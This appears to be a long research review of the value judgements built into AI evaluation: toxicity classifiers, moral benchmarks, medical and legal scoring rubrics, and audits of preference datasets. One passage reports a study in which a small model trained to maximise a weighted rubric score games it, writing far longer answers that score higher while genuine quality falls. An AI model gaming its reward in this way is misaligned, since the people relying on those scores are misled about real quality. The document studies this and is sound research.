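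Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition ranks good manners above other qualities people might want in a conversation. A polite argument that some group deserves fewer rights may be rated less toxic than friends swearing at each other. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, misses much implicit hate speech.

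They also object to the definition on empirical grounds. In one experiment they cite, people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, so toxicity doesn't always drive readers away. The public definition also requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the annotators who labelled Jigsaw's training data could call a comment toxic if it met either condition.

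The scores also depend heavily on who is speaking and in what language. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It flags African American English and reclaimed slurs too often. In Jigsaw's early tests, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, a result Jigsaw published and treated as a mistake. Swearing among friends is a harder case, because whether it is rude depends on whose manners one takes as the standard. Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were, so outsiders can't tell whether the scores for African American English come from the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw.

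There is a further problem with reading the score as a probability. Gehman and colleagues did so because Jigsaw had calibrated it, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the calibration used a set in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that a comment scores 0.8, and that the score is accurate for such a set. The odds that it is toxic are then 4 to 1. If only 5% of the comments on a real website are toxic, the odds fall to

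4 × (5 / 95) ≈ 0.21

which is a probability of about 17%. A researcher who uses the common cut-off of 0.5 would still label the comment toxic, although it is probably harmless. The cut-off is a pass mark of the kind Rudner had in mind, and Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often don't report which one they used.

Jigsaw also changed the classifier over the years, often without telling anyone. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts in February 2023, and the number rated toxic fell by nearly half, from 21,744 to 11,676. They then rescored the stored outputs of the 37 models in HELM. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd on the same outputs. The new version of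 the classifier may have been better, since Jigsaw was trying to fix known biases. But anyone who compared a model scored in 2020 with one scored in 2023 was applying two standards of toxicity and attributing the difference to the models.

Perspective's errors become hard to see when developers use it both to filter training data and to grade the finished model. Suppose a company removes every text that Perspective flags from its training data. The model sees less African American English and so writes less of it. Perspective then gives the model a good score partly for that reason, and the company concludes that the filter worked. Hartmann and colleagues describe this loop but haven't measured how much it shifts any particular model's score.

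Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Jigsaw published more about its classifier than most of its competitors did about theirs, which is one reason we know so much about its faults. In realistic tests of hate speech detection, the classifier performed very poorly but still beat the academic alternatives.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the decision to lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to study the classifier, but not to run RealToxicityPrompts in its old form, because each new model writes new continuations that Perspective will no longer be there to score. To compare a model released in 2027 with the published results of earlier ones, researchers will have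 to rescore the old outputs with another tool, and many of those outputs were never released.

The replacements also rely on a value judgement. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so its scores reflect the idea of toxicity used to label that data. Newer classifiers such as Llama Guard let users write their own definition in the prompt. This is more transparent because the definition is written out, but two teams can now both report "toxicity" and mean different things.

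### Moral questions with an answer key

The annotators for Global MMLU marked every question they saw from Moral Scenarios, the part of MMLU that asks about American moral standards, as culture-bound. Moral Scenarios takes its format from ETHICS, an earlier dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, who also made MMLU. ETHICS has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. In the everyday morality examples, a model reads a short account of what somebody did and decides whether it was clearly wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues left out cases on which their annotators disagreed, to test only what they called shared human values. This removes obvious dilemmas, but a case can look uncontroversial simply because all the annotators come from similar places.

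In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements, some of them from the ETHICS benchmark. Anyone could type in an action and get a verdict such as "it's wrong". Talat and colleagues objected that Delphi presented crowdworkers' judgements as what is right, when they describe what some people think. In *Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics* (2022), LaCroix and Luccioni concluded that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. They preferred to talk about values, because that requires saying whose values they are.

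Delphi's developers answered that it was a research prototype, meant to describe people's moral judgements and not to give advice. This is a fair defence of the research, since how well a model predicts crowdworkers' opinions is a factual question, but a poor one for the public version, because "it's wrong" is a moral verdict in ordinary English, whatever the developers meant.

Later benchmarks have often repeated the problem of treating the majority's view as the correct answer. AlKhamissi and colleagues list six examples, including MoralBench and Social Chemistry 101. MoralBench also builds on a psychological theory developed largely by studying Western, educated and rich populations.

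A majority vote throws away a lot of information. Suppose that 95% of people in one country and 55% in another say that an act is wrong. The key says "wrong" for both, and a model that answers "wrong" gets full marks twice, though in the second country nearly half the people disagree with it. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, proposes comparing whole distributions of answers instead. The World Values Benchmark in this thesis puts questions from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion poll, to a model and works out how likely the model is to give each answer. It then measures the distance between the model's distribution and each country's by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the distribution of people's answers and Q the model's, one way to write it is

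D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over the possible answers x. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. A model that says "wrong" 95% of the time would score 0 against the first country and about 0.69 against the second, so the difference that the majority vote hid is now visible.

Johnson tested this method on PaLM, a Google model from 2022. On whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands. Small changes in wording, such as asking how "important" or how "unimportant" religion is, also affected the answers, so the method averages over several versions of each question. These results are not evidence about current models, but they show that such a test can report which countries' answers a model's are closest to without calling any answer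 correct.

The benchmark still depends on choices, such as which questions to include in the survey. Comparing countries is also open to the objection that a country is not a culture. The distances don't establish which country a model should resemble, if any. Johnson intends the benchmark as a description and leaves that decision to others.

MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, grades models' reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas rather than checking for a single correct verdict. Experts wrote criteria for each dilemma, such as whether the model identifies a certain risk or weighs one duty against another. Two models can in principle reach opposite conclusions and both score well, but the experts still had to decide which considerations a good answer must mention.

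## Which values do scoring rubrics build in?

Like the experts behind MoReBench, people who write rubrics for medicine, law and finance must decide what a good answer should contain, and they usually decide how many points each item is worth. The best-documented case is HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, some with lay users and some with professionals, and a model has to write the next reply in each. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians for the benchmark, and its rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: a reply gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.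 Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many.

An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is then

score = (sum of the points, positive and negative, of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, raise any negative result to zero, so a dangerous answer counts no worse than an empty one. They tested their own medical assistant on a message from a clinician whose haemophilia patient was bleeding into a joint, with falling blood pressure. The rubric had four criteria:

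- Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences (+10)
- Fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10)
- Mentions giving fluids (+7)
- Gives a specific dose of clotting factor (+8)

The assistant recommended fluids but gave no dose and never said to call for help. It scored −3 out of a possible 25 points, or −12%, which is raised to zero. A reply that said only "call the rapid response team now" would have earned 10 points, or 40%. The rubric therefore gives more weight to getting help than to knowing the treatment. This is a value judgement, though few people would reject it when a patient is bleeding.

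The judge, GPT-4.1, seems to apply the criteria about as well as physicians do. Agnoli and colleagues compared its grades with physicians' grades on 3,000 examples, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and counts "met" and "not met" equally. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. This is a reason to trust the grading, but it isn't evidence about whether the criteria or their weights are right.

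### How weights set priorities

Suppose someone has had a sore throat for four days and asks a chatbot what to do. An invented rubric gives 8 points for urging them to see a doctor and 4 for home-care steps, and takes away 4 for lecturing them. Answer A tells the user to see a doctor and scolds them for waiting so long. Answer B recommends only rest, fluids and a painkiller.

| Answer | Criteria met | Score | Score with the two positive weights swapped |
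|---|---|---|---|
| A | Urges seeing a doctor, lectures | (8 − 4) / 12 = 33% | (4 − 4) / 12 = 0% |
| B | Gives home-care steps | 4 / 12 = 33% | 8 / 12 = 67% |

The answers tie under the first set of weights, and B wins easily under the second. A developer comparing two models on many such questions could pick either model, depending on which weights the rubric's author chose.

Part of the choice is factual. A physician might defend the 8 points by citing how often a sore throat turns out to be serious, and evidence can settle that. But the physician also has to weigh a missed infection against many needless appointments, which is the same trade-off as in Rudner's argument about pass marks. The cost of an appointment also depends on the user, yet the weight is the same whether the visit is free and nearby or costs a day's wages.

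Weighting all criteria equally is also a value judgment. If a warning about a drug interaction and a polite tone each earn one point, the rubric treats them as equally important. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) give each case in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, 30 equally weighted criteria. They acknowledge that equal weights can't reflect how much more serious some errors are than others.

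Some rubrics openly include a social value. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, gives points for considering social determinants of health, such as poverty, and for avoiding bias. Its makers believe it is the first medical benchmark for language models with a dedicated part for equity. *WHBench* also states that its point values reflect clinical severity. That is a sensible basis for deciding how heavily to penalize a wrong dose, but it's hard to see how clinical severity alone could determine the penalty for an unfair assumption about a patient.

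### Points for saying more

A weighted sum also assumes that enough small merits can make up for a large omission. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the effect of training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to maximise such a sum. It measured the result on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria and on its consensus criteria, which the training had not used.

| Qwen3-4B | Conversation-specific criteria | Consensus criteria |
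|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on the same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |

After training, the model wrote answers four times as long. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", it produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text. Two LLM judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all.

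The all-or-nothing groups recovered about a third of the loss without changing the criteria's wording, so adding up the points was part of the problem. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of the loss. Even the paper's own method, which also rewrites the groups and adds conditions for failing them, reached only 36.8 on the consensus criteria.

Long rubrics seem to favour thorough answers even when nobody trains on them. To set a threshold for their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues asked physicians at top-tier Chinese hospitals to answer 285 of the cases, and had other physicians grade the answers. On average, the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The 11 language models they tested met between 40% and 52%. The comparison is rough, because the models answered all 2,500 cases and were graded by an LLM. Still, it seems unlikely that all 11 models give better advice than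 the doctors.

Length is a likely explanation. In WHBench the experts' answers average 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. Perhaps the doctors left out things that patients need to know, or were in a hurry. But a good doctor may also think that a frightened patient needs two clear instructions more than fifteen correct ones, and that doctor will lose points on a rubric with 30 items.

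Agnoli and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness, and 38.2% overall. Physicians wrote these criteria for a chatbot's reply to a patient, and whether a search summary should be as complete depends on what it is for. The finding on errors doesn't depend on that purpose. Where a rubric listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews contained it.

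### What physicians disagree about

If rubrics depend on value judgements, physicians with different values might grade differently. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for such differences in 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians. Each judgement records whether one physician thought one answer met one of the 34 consensus criteria. Usually two physicians judged the same case, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

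Much of what they were judging sounds evaluative. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the requirements in the criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones, and by majority vote about 70% came out as normative. This figure is soft. Individually the models put the share anywhere from 71% to 91%. They gave the same label 80% of the time, but they chose "normative" so often that chance alone would have produced 65% agreement. The usual correction for chance gives

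(0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.43

which counts as moderate agreement. "Normative" is also a broad label, and a requirement can call for an "appropriate" level of detail without touching on anything people argue about.

Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the variation in the judgements came from. Part of it would be due to the physician if some physicians generally said "met" more readily than others, and part would be due to the criterion if answers met some criteria more often than others.

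| Source of variation in the judgements | Share |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 81.8% |

Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians disagreed more about criteria with more normative wording, but wording, criterion length and answer length together explained only 1.2% of the disagreement.

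The 2.4% gives some support to the view that physicians' personal values hardly matter to HealthBench. If the result depended heavily on which physicians OpenAI hired, that figure should have been larger. A developer can be fairly confident that replacing one physician with another of the same kind wouldn't change much.

However, the 2.4% only measures how strict each physician is overall. If Dr. Rossi were strict about emergency referrals and lenient about tone, and Dr. Chen were the reverse, they could say "met" equally often, and the model would show no difference between them. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician's strictness to vary by criterion, these differences accounted for about half of the share first attributed to the criterion, or roughly 8% of all the variation. That is modest, but more than three times the 2.4%. The unexplained 81.8% may contain further differences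 of this kind, or it may be mostly inconsistency. No physician judged the same case twice, so the two can't be separated with these data.

A second problem is that the physicians judged only whether an answer met a criterion, not whether the criterion belonged in the rubric or deserved its weight. A health economist who thinks chatbots send far too many people to the doctor can still see that an answer recommends a visit.

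The low figure could also reflect values that physicians share, which an analysis of their disagreement can't detect. Suppose all 262 physicians believe that a chatbot should send a worried user to a doctor. They would all include that criterion, give it a high weight, and agree on when an answer meets it. Differences between physicians would then explain none of the variation in scores, even though their shared belief determined the scores.

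Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but in only 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that fuller scenarios would reduce disagreement, and they are probably right. But this result does not clearly favour the first reading, because a physician's attitude to risk can also matter most when information is missing and the physician has to imagine the patient and decide how much to worry.

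Researchers could test the two readings by asking patients, nurses and people who pay for health care to weight the same criteria, then comparing each group's average weights. If the groups gave similar weights, the physicians' shared values would look like everyone's. The second reading seems much more plausible for criteria about when to see a doctor than for warfarin doses, since doctors have more experience of missed illness than their patients and a professional interest in being consulted.

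### Do the weights need a stated reason?

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, object that people write and weight HealthBench's criteria "without a transparent rationale for why one element is prioritized over another". They add that different items may therefore follow different subjective standards, and nobody can tell whether a "correct" answer matches medical guidelines.

The paper's alternative, also called GAPS, uses an AI agent to derive its scoring criteria from a guideline and the research behind it. The first version has 92 questions on lung cancer and 1,691 criteria. The agent sorts desirable content into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have, and errors into four levels of harm. An answer with an error at the worst level, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take, scores zero whatever else it contains.

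This last rule differs sharply from HealthBench's. Suppose an answer meets every positive criterion, for a total of 40 points, but also recommends a dangerous drug, which loses it 10 points. HealthBench would score it 30/40, or 75%, while GAPS would score it zero. GAPS's rule is attractive for a system that talks directly to patients, but it may throw away too much useful information for a tool whose every suggestion is checked by a specialist. Medical evidence can't determine which rule to use, even though it can establish how dangerous the drug is.

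GAPS doesn't fully avoid its own objection either. Its formula weights each tier, but the paper doesn't state the weights or give a reason for choosing any particular ones. The guideline behind it also depends on value judgements. Trials can show that a treatment adds two months of life and causes severe nausea, but a panel has to decide whether to recommend it. Still, GAPS improves on an anonymous +7 because readers can look up the guideline and see who wrote it.

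A defender of expert-written rubrics could reply that experts mostly agree about them. The best evidence comes from law and finance. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria. It uses weights from −10 to +10 and HealthBench's formula. Only a model's average is set to zero if negative, so here a harmful answer does count as worse than an empty one. Experts had to choose one of six descriptions before choosing a number, so each weight has at least a general reason behind it. Eight points or more means that an answer without the item would fail to address the question, and three or fewer means that the item is nice to have.

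Other experts then checked whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task, and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. That is good evidence that the criteria aren't one person's eccentric opinions and that few contain professional errors. The reviewers had to write a short justification whether they agreed or disagreed, so they probably weren't approving criteria without thinking about them.

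But as Akyürek and colleagues describe it, the question didn't cover the weights or what the rubric left out. One finance task asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock. Its rubric gives 10 points for the correct liquidity ratio formula and 10 for at least three numerical warning signs. A reviewer could accept both criteria as relevant and still think that the formula matters far more, or that two warning signs would be enough. Approving someone else's criterion is also easier than coming up with it independently. A harder test would have two experts write and weight rubrics for the same task without seeing each other's work.

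The reviewers were also experts in the same fields as the authors, so the figure has the same limitation as the HealthBench study. One category of PRBench's legal criteria covers disclaimers and respect for "unauthorized practice of law" rules, which reserve some legal work for lawyers. Those rules protect clients from bad advice and lawyers from competition. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might want a chatbot to go further than the rules allow. Lawyers could all agree on such a criterion without anyone considering the tenant's view.

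Criteria that everyone accepts may still measure quality poorly. The survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues describes JudgmentBench, a study of legal tasks that compared two ways of recovering a known ranking of answers by quality. Comparing answers in pairs gave a ranking that correlated with the known one at 0.908, while rubric scores gave a correlation of only 0.150. This is one study, and its rubrics weren't PRBench's, but it suggests that lawyers recognise good work by something their lists of criteria don't capture.

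### The same test with a Christian rubric

Studies of agreement don't show how much a shared set of values changes the scores. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* tests this more directly by grading answers to the same questions under two sets of values. The general benchmark, FAI-G-ST, has 807 questions about seven areas of life and grades the answers by a standard meant to suit people of many worldviews. The Christian benchmark, FAI-C-ST, uses the same questions and arithmetic but different rubric definitions and different instructions for the LLM judges, each of which plays a Christian expert on the area in question.

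All 20 models scored 10 to 22 points lower on the Christian version. The average fell from 78 to 61 out of 100, and the drop varied by subject.

| Area | Points lost | Christian rubric | General rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Character | 10 | 56 | 66 |
| Relationships | 11 | 73 | 84 |
| Finances | 16 | 67 | 83 |
| Meaning | 19 | 55 | 74 |
| Happiness | 21 | 61 | 82 |
| Faith | 31 | 48 | 79 |

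In one example, a user is struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical answer presents forgiveness as a tool for the user's own healing and suggests journaling and a therapist. It scores well under the general rubric and badly under the Christian one, which treats forgiveness as a moral duty. An answer that cites Ephesians and suggests prayer, and perhaps a pastor or counsellor, scores well under the Christian rubric.

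The order of the models changed too. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 shared first place under the general rubric with 85 points, but fell to joint eighth under the Christian one with 63. Qwen3 235B rose from joint sixth to first. Unlike the rankings of image models, which Hardt found mostly hold when the pictures change, these rankings changed with the values in the rubric. Many of the models are only a point or two apart, so their exact places mean little. But the two Groks lost 22 points and Qwen3 only 13, a difference that is harder to attribute to noise.

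A score for "flourishing" therefore means little unless the reader knows whose idea of flourishing the rubric uses. This is also true of the general version, which gave the journaling answer good marks based on a view of what forgiveness is for. The small change for health suggests that the two views agree on much of medical advice, which is somewhat reassuring about HealthBench.

The paper also concludes that current models default to "Procedural Secularism", meaning that they avoid theological commitments, put individual autonomy first and rely on the language of therapy. The results fit that description, but the drop in scores is weak evidence for it. The Christian rubric rewards something that most of the questions don't ask for, so almost any answer written for a general audience would lose points. A Buddhist or strictly utilitarian rubric might well produce a similar drop. The models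 also weren't instructed to answer as Christians, and the paper leaves open how much such an instruction would raise their scores.

The comparison may also be imperfect, because the paper describes the two question sets as identical in one place and as "aligned but revised" in another. LLMs graded all the open-ended answers, so in practice the Christian standard is a language model's simulation of a Christian expert. The main pattern held with two judge models, but both came from OpenAI. Having pastors and theologians grade a sample of the answers would show whether they recognise the standard as their own. The paper lists this as future work, along with versions for other faiths and moral traditions.

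## What do preference datasets reward, and how can it be read off the data?

Preference data don't record annotators' reasons, so researchers have to work out from thousands of examples what the data reward. Some start with a list of human values and look for them in the text. Others use a program to find how the answers differ, then check which differences correlate with annotators' choices.

### Looking for values on a list

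Both kinds of audit have used HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 161,000 comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022 to train helpful and harmless assistants. Each comparison contains two conversations, which usually differ only in the assistant's last reply, and a record of which one the annotator chose.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to identify the values in HH-RLHF. They searched nine journals, most of them in philosophy, for the phrase "human value" and grouped the papers they found under seven headings. Five researchers then assigned one value to each of 6,501 texts from the dataset. On a trial set of 200 texts, their agreement was 0.85 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

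| Value | Share of texts | A user's message with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37% | Asks where to get a flu vaccination |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 31% | Asks which branch of the military is largest |
| Duty and accountability | 10% | Plans to rob a dentist |
| Civility and tolerance | 8% | Compares an ethnic group to animals |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6% | Wants to feel less anxious around people |
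| Well-being and peace | 6% | Wants to lose ten pounds quickly |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3% | Asks why hitting a dog is wrong |

Obi and colleagues used these labels to train a classifier, which was right about 80% of the time. It did worst on empathy and well-being, for which it had few examples. They ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other training datasets, and justice and rights stayed below 2% in each. They concluded that the data lean heavily towards information and underrepresent social and civic values. They worry about the resulting models being used in medicine or law enforcement.

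The examples in the table suggest a simpler reading, that the labels mostly describe what the user asked about. The military question would be labelled "wisdom and knowledge" whether the reply was right, wrong or rude. In one text labelled "civility and tolerance", a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the annotator chose a reply that goes along with the request. Obi and colleagues rightly call this reply unethical, so the label identifies civility as the topic without indicating whether the reply was civil.

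The labelled sample also pooled chosen and rejected texts, so the 3% for justice measures how often the subject came up, not whether annotators rewarded it. When Obi and colleagues later ran the classifier on the two groups separately, the shares were almost the same: 33.84% of chosen and 33.71% of rejected texts were about wisdom and knowledge, and 1.76% of both were about justice. The shares could be this close even if the annotators cared about values, because the two conversations in a pair share the user's messages, which largely determine the label. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words), so in a long conversation it may never have reached the replies that differed.

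The list of seven headings is a value choice too. It treats looking for information as a human value on a par with justice and gives information two headings, which is part of why information ranks first. It has no heading for faith, tradition or loyalty. Whether 3% is too small a share for justice depends on what people ought to be discussing with a chatbot. If most of them want recipes and train times, 3% might be enough.

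Later audits with lists have compared chosen answers with rejected ones. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, had a language model name the values in each answer in four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, and then counted the pairs in which only one answer expressed a given value. In these pairs, deception appeared more often in rejected answers than in chosen ones (1,095 to 685), but so did honesty (17,197 to 14,286). The model may well have found honesty in answers such as "I'm sorry, I don't know", which annotators may have rejected because they were useless. It's unlikely that annotators dislike honesty itself. The labels are also rough. People who checked them confirmed the value in 77% of cases on average, but in only 38% for empathy.

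A reward model trained on the choices can also show what a dataset rewards. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) labelled the HH-RLHF texts for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, and estimated how much each one added to a reward model's score. Before training on HH-RLHF, harmless texts scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, other features being equal. After training, they scored 2.09 points higher. HH-RLHF therefore rewards harmlessness, though the trained model still scored the rejected text higher in 26% of pairs.

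Newer lists of values are longer. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) uses 66 values and has a language model estimate, for each one, which of two answers someone committed to that value would prefer. Even with a long list, this kind of audit can't find a preference that the list leaves out.

### Starting without a list

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by taking the features from the data. Its method, first released in October 2025, depends on distinguishing between two things a dataset can contain.

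A *measurable preference* is a feature that differs between the replies offered to annotators. An *expressed preference* is a feature that predicts which reply the annotators chose. In the example of the father who keeps falling, suppose both replies always defend his right to stay at home. Then annotators can't choose a reply that defends the family's duties, and the dataset can't measure that preference. If the replies differ on this point but annotators choose each side equally often, the preference is measurable, but the annotators as a group haven't expressed one.

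The method has four steps.

1. **Embed the answers and subtract.** An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting answer B's list from answer A's gives a numerical summary of how the two differ, which no human can read.
2. **Train a sparse autoencoder.** This is a small neural network that compresses the 1,536 numbers into 32 and then tries to rebuild the original list from them. It may use only about four of the 32 for any one pair and has to leave the rest at zero. Under this restriction, each of the 32 tends to settle on one recurring kind of difference, such as the use of emojis. Its value is positive if answer A has more of the feature, negative if B does, and zero if the feature is irrelevant to the pair.
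3. **Describe each feature in words.** GPT-5 looks at five pairs with large values of a feature and says what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values.
4. **Regress the choices on the feature.** This estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen.

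The formula for the last step resembles the Bradley–Terry model:

P(annotator chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γℓ))

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted to the data. A positive β means that annotators tend to choose answers with the feature. The formula includes ℓ because annotators often favour long answers. Refusals are usually short, so without ℓ a dislike of short answers could look like a dislike of refusals.

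Only the fourth step uses the annotators' choices, so a developer can run the first three before paying for labels, and generate different answers if the existing ones don't vary in the right ways.

Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values, but they saw different kinds of answers. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with "diverse values", which differ in substance, for instance in whether they stress social justice or offer practical steps. The same people following the same instruction would therefore have produced quite different preference data in the two datasets.

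### What seven datasets reward

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems, and those in languages other than English. They report each effect as a change in win rate, meaning how much more often answer A wins when A has more of the feature than when B does. Because they put the answers in random order, one can convert this into a rough win rate for answers with the feature. If they win a share p of their comparisons, then

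change = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so a change of −31 points means that p is about 34.5%. The table includes this conversion, and takes the figures for PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu 3 from the longer tables that Movva and colleagues released in October 2025.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 34.5% |
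| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 59.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 43% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 46% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises eco-friendly options | −34 | 33% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of a list | −48 | 26% |
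| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 53.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 33% |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils a request that breaks content guidelines | +10 | 55% |

The strongest preference in the public's votes on LMArena (now Arena) is against refusals. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs with the largest values of this feature and found that the winning answer had often complied with a toxic request. Annotators for HH-RLHF slightly preferred the opposite, choosing answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests about 43% of the time. That is a surprisingly weak signal from a dataset partly meant to teach harmlessness.

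In PRISM, answers lose both when they decline to give an opinion and when they assert one firmly. Movva and colleagues think that annotators wanted the model to discuss abortion or religion, but in a balanced way. That fits another result, in which a neutral, formal tone without partisan language gained 9 points. However, in the longer tables, a neutral, informational tone that avoids personal opinions lost 8 points, though most readers would take the two descriptions to mean nearly the same thing. The safest conclusion is that PRISM rewards some kind of neutrality that still engages with the topic, but that one-line descriptions aren't precise enough to show which kind.

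In Community Alignment, an answer that stresses sustainability wins only about a third of the time. The examples suggest that people rejected these answers because they hadn't asked about the environment. One user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommends renting or thrift shopping for the planet's sake. Another wants to build a first website and gets advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since about three quarters of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

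Irrelevance probably doesn't fully explain the penalty, because its size varied with the annotators' politics and country. Movva and colleagues estimate an average effect of −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between annotators. If the effects follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, about 10% of annotators leaned towards the eco-friendly answers. Annotators disagreed most about formatting. Most of them strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose.

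A reward model trained on these choices has no access to the explanation. It may learn to penalize mentions of sustainability in general, and then give a low score to a good answer about heating a house with lower emissions. Something similar could happen with HH-RLHF, where annotators disliked answers that expressed uncertainty. They may have wanted a useful reply, but a model could learn never to express uncertainty.

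### How far to trust these readings

Movva and colleagues tested how well the features predict annotators' choices using AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method, which uses only a few active features per pair, averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained directly on the same data. On average, it achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, which is good for a method whose workings people can inspect.

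The results vary widely around that average, though, with the features achieving 93% of the reward model's improvement on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The 32 features therefore miss most of what makes HH-RLHF's choices predictable. Movva and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arises because the autoencoder receives only the answers, not the prompts. That seems likely for a dataset about harm, since a paragraph on dosing is helpful or dangerous depending on who asked for it and why.

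Some Community Alignment annotators had written down reasons for their choices. In 60.4% of cases, at least one active feature matched the annotator's stated reason, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 features and found all of them understandable and 41 helpful. Of the new method's 50 features, 43 were significant, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that asks a language model to propose principles behind the choices. The earlier method also missed LMArena's preference for unsafe answers.

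The verbal descriptions of the features are the least reliable part of the method. The average correlation between a feature and its description, as applied by a model, was only 0.33, and about 20 of the 32 features per dataset passed the significance test. Movva and colleagues advise treating the descriptions as a starting point and then reading the examples, which is how they worked out what explained the eco-friendly answers.

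They also warn that the features correlate with annotators' choices but may not cause them. Refusals on LMArena may lose partly because they are preachy or vague, and the regression controls only for length. Testing this would require showing annotators pairs of answers that differ only in whether they refuse. The distinction between correlation and cause matters less for predicting what a model will learn, because a reward model can learn any feature that correlates with being chosen, even if it didn't influence the annotator.

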